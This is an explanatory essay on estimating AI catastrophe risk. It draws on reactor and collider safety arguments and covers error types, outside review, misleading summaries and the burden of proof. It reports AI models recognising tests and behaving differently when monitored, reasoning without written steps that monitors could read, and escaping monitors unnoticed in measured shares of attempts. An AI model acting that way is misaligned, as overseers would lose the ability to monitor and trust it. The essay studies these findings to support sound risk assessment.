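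The nearest precedent is a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Physicists calculated that the chance of the collider creating matter that could destroy the earth was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Even if each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument did treat the earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed the alternative. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed and corrected this flaw. Their revised estimate was even lower, so correcting a flaw does not always raise the estimated risk.

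Ord and colleagues divide such flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. For an AI estimate, an error of theory might be the belief that good behavior in tests predicts good behavior in use. An error of model might be leaving out a way the AI could get around the monitor, and an error of calculation might be using the wrong denominator. Repeating the arithmetic catches only errors of calculation. A range produced by sampling the inputs many times, as the Study's was, usually doesn't account for any of the three.

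Extremely small risk estimates deserve the most suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal analysis, discusses a physicist's remark that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 1 in 10^40. Any realistic chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far larger, so the figure is evidence of little more than the physicist's confidence in the theory.

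A developer can reduce this kind of doubt by giving a second argument that does not depend on the first, as physicists at the Large Hadron Collider did. They argued that any black hole the collider made would evaporate almost at once. If that was wrong, a stable black hole would be dangerous only if it could also lose its electric charge quickly, which known physics makes unlikely. If both points were wrong, the long survival of dense stars would still limit how fast the black hole could grow. A comparable argument about an AI model would hold even if, for example, the tests of the model's honesty were worthless.

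Sometimes the evidence supports no defensible range. Anthropic's measure of test awareness rose from 32 percent of audits for Claude Opus 5 to 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, but, as cheema objected, the company has barely estimated how this awareness affects the models' behavior. An honest estimator would then say that the size of this error is unknown, as the Review Group did in 1978.

### Outside checks and honest summaries

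An outside check can be valuable even before it begins. After a search missed Anthropic's fourth incident, the company discovered the missing transcripts because it had to look again at what it had while assembling material for METR, the outside evaluator.

Repeating the calculation requires more, including the raw evidence behind the report. Some of that evidence is too sensitive to publish, so Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which vetted reviewers see more than the public does. The public should at least learn who the reviewers were, what they could not see and whether the developer could block their conclusions.

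A review by the model itself is a weak substitute. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review may catch errors of logic, but the central concern is that a model might conceal something, and a model that did so would be an unreliable judge of whether it had. Ord and colleagues recommend a more demanding exercise, in which one team makes the estimate and another tries to show that the danger is real, with repeated rounds of criticism.

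Even a careful calculation can have a misleading summary. According to notes to the policy statement that Hendrie sent to Congress, Lewis told the Commission that the Study's Executive Summary did not summarize the report at all. He had concluded that it was meant as a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and he thought it should not have been attached to the report.

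Readers can check for this without technical training. They can list the limitations in the body of a document and look for each one in the summary, the press release and the company's public statements. The August report, for example, lists two limitations of its misalignment rating besides covert capabilities and sudden changes as models grow: models may recognize tests more often than the company knows, and some misalignment that appears only in particular situations may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Anyone who quotes the "low" rating without these limitations repeats the mistake the Commission tried to correct in 1979.

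### How far the reactor comparison holds

Several AI researchers take nuclear safety as a model. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that risk modeling helped make nuclear power and aviation much safer. They found that all five industries they surveyed combine probabilities with fixed requirements for the outcomes they consider unacceptable. They want the same combination for AI, but acknowledge that developers cannot yet give firm guarantees about systems whose inner workings they barely understand.

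Jackson and colleagues come closer to rejecting the comparison. They cite the Study as a direct inspiration because it showed that analysts could break a complex failure into parts and estimate each one. But they consider the classical method a poor fit for AI without major changes. The method assumes that analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system can fail, which is more realistic for a reactor with a fixed purpose than for a system that people can use for almost anything.

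The Study had records for pumps, valves and diesel generators, and AI developers have nothing equivalent for the failure of a monitor or of a model's training. This difference is easy to exaggerate, because the Study also had no data on how operators would behave after a major pipe break. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues similarly that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on, and managers still had to decide. The paper concludes that AI differs from such cases only in degree.

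The speed of change is a stronger objection. A valve bought this year will probably fail about as often as a similar valve bought last year. AI safeguards do not stay reliable in the same way, because the models they are meant to control keep improving. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers commonly use one advanced model to watch another by reading its actions and written reasoning. This works less well if a model can do difficult work without writing anything down. AISI estimates, as reported by 凤凰网科技, that earlier models could solve mathematics problems without written steps only if a strong competition student would need about 6 minutes to solve them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes.

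*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind these results, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A failure rate measured on one model may therefore not hold for the next. The trend is not uniform, though. A newer model that AISI tested under the code name DERWENT escaped unnoticed in 32 percent of its attempts, a lower rate than Mythos 5.2's, and the monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

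The deepest difference is that an AI model, unlike a valve, may be able to recognize a test. AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. This could bias the results in either direction. A model that treats a situation as a test might hide behavior it would otherwise show, which makes the results too reassuring, or act more recklessly because it treats the situation as unreal, which makes them too alarming. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behavior on the grounds that the model took the situation to be unreal, since the models' reasons for concluding that their targets were simulated were often invalid.

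An AI developer can run the same model through a dangerous scenario thousands of times and keep every transcript, whereas reactor analysts could not melt a thousand cores to measure how often containments fail. By the rule used earlier for reactor-years, 3,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. That conclusion holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both, and more tests of the same kind cannot establish either condition.

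On balance, the comparison is more useful as a warning about AI risk estimates than as a template for them. The Study had better component data than AI developers have, a more stable technology, and parts that did not behave differently when inspected, and it still could not justify an error factor of 5. An AI developer who claims similar precision needs stronger evidence than the Study had.

### What a rough number can support

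Rejecting every imprecise estimate would also be a mistake. Touzet and colleagues argue that even rough numbers help decision makers compare dangers, find the steps where AI adds the most risk and choose which uncertainty to study next. Jackson and colleagues add that two models may disagree widely about total damage but agree on which of three defenses would prevent the most. However, Touzet and colleagues also warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially precise ones.

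The total in the three-safeguard example means nothing outside the example, but writing out the calculation showed that improving the individual safeguards would achieve almost nothing until someone had dealt with the shared cause and checked the argument. A company that called all three safeguards "strong" without writing out the calculation might have missed this.

Agreement between risk models is convincing only if they do not share a mistake. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software, for instance, is probably also good at avoiding detection. Two risk models that both ignore these connections can agree on a ranking and both be wrong. Analysts who try to include the connections soon reach the limit of what they can estimate, because five inputs form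 10 pairs that might be related and ten inputs form 45.

The strength of evidence required should therefore depend on how the estimate will be used, as it did in the NRC's 1979 rules. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a lower bound may be enough to decide which defense to build first, because the aim is to find a large danger and reduce it. A decision to release a model because its risk is below a limit needs an upper bound. An estimate that leaves out unknown pathways can help decide which defense to build first, but it can't show that the risk is below the limit.

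### Uncertainty and the burden of proof

Doubt about an argument applies to alarming estimates as well as reassuring ones. Ord and colleagues explain that such doubt raises extremely low estimates, because almost any alternative is higher, and lowers extremely high ones for the opposite reason.

The size of the effect is not symmetric, however. Suppose someone estimates a 50 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, and apply the same invented doubts as before: a 5 percent chance that the argument is unsound, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it is. The estimate becomes

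0.50 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.48.

Those doubts raised the one-in-a-million estimate about 5,000-fold but lower the 50 percent estimate only to 48 percent. A more skeptical reader who saw an 80 percent chance that the alarming argument is unsound, and only a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in that case, would arrive at about 11 percent. Such strong doubt is not unreasonable for a long chain of reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. The risk in this example remains serious only because the skeptic still gives the argument a one-in-five chance of being right.

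Some critics object that if a small chance of error can outweigh any reassuring calculation, this reasoning might seem to forbid almost everything, including dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows a plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel. A related objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could demand action by describing a terrible enough outcome with a tiny probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply can persuade only people who accept those estimates.

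When a risk estimate is uncertain, the decision can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a government sets the acceptable chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per year, and the best available estimate for a model ranges from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. If the developer must show that the risk is below the limit, the model is blocked, because the top of the range is ten times the limit. If the government must show that the risk is above the limit, the model is permitted, because the bottom of the range is a hundredth of the limit. A narrower range is less likely to include the limit, so the choice of rule is less likely to matter. With a range of 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000, for example, both rules would permit the model.

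Each choice has reasons behind it. Developers create the risk, profit from the product and control most of the evidence, and nobody can reverse a catastrophe. But no developer can prove that a catastrophe is impossible, and a rule that demands near-proof could block useful systems indefinitely or shift their development to places with weaker rules. Touzet and colleagues deliberately leave the acceptable level of risk to policymakers.

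Setting the limit is also a value judgment, and a stricter limit requires stronger evidence. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues considered an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. A limit of 10 expected deaths would lower that to 0.0015 percent. Ord and colleagues thought the existing safety report could not justify even the 0.15 percent figure without further work.

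The collider has since run for years without a catastrophe, but that does not settle who was right, because it would almost certainly have done so even if the risk had been 1 in 10 million. Its record also cannot settle whether the physicists should have had to prove their case before they switched the machine on.
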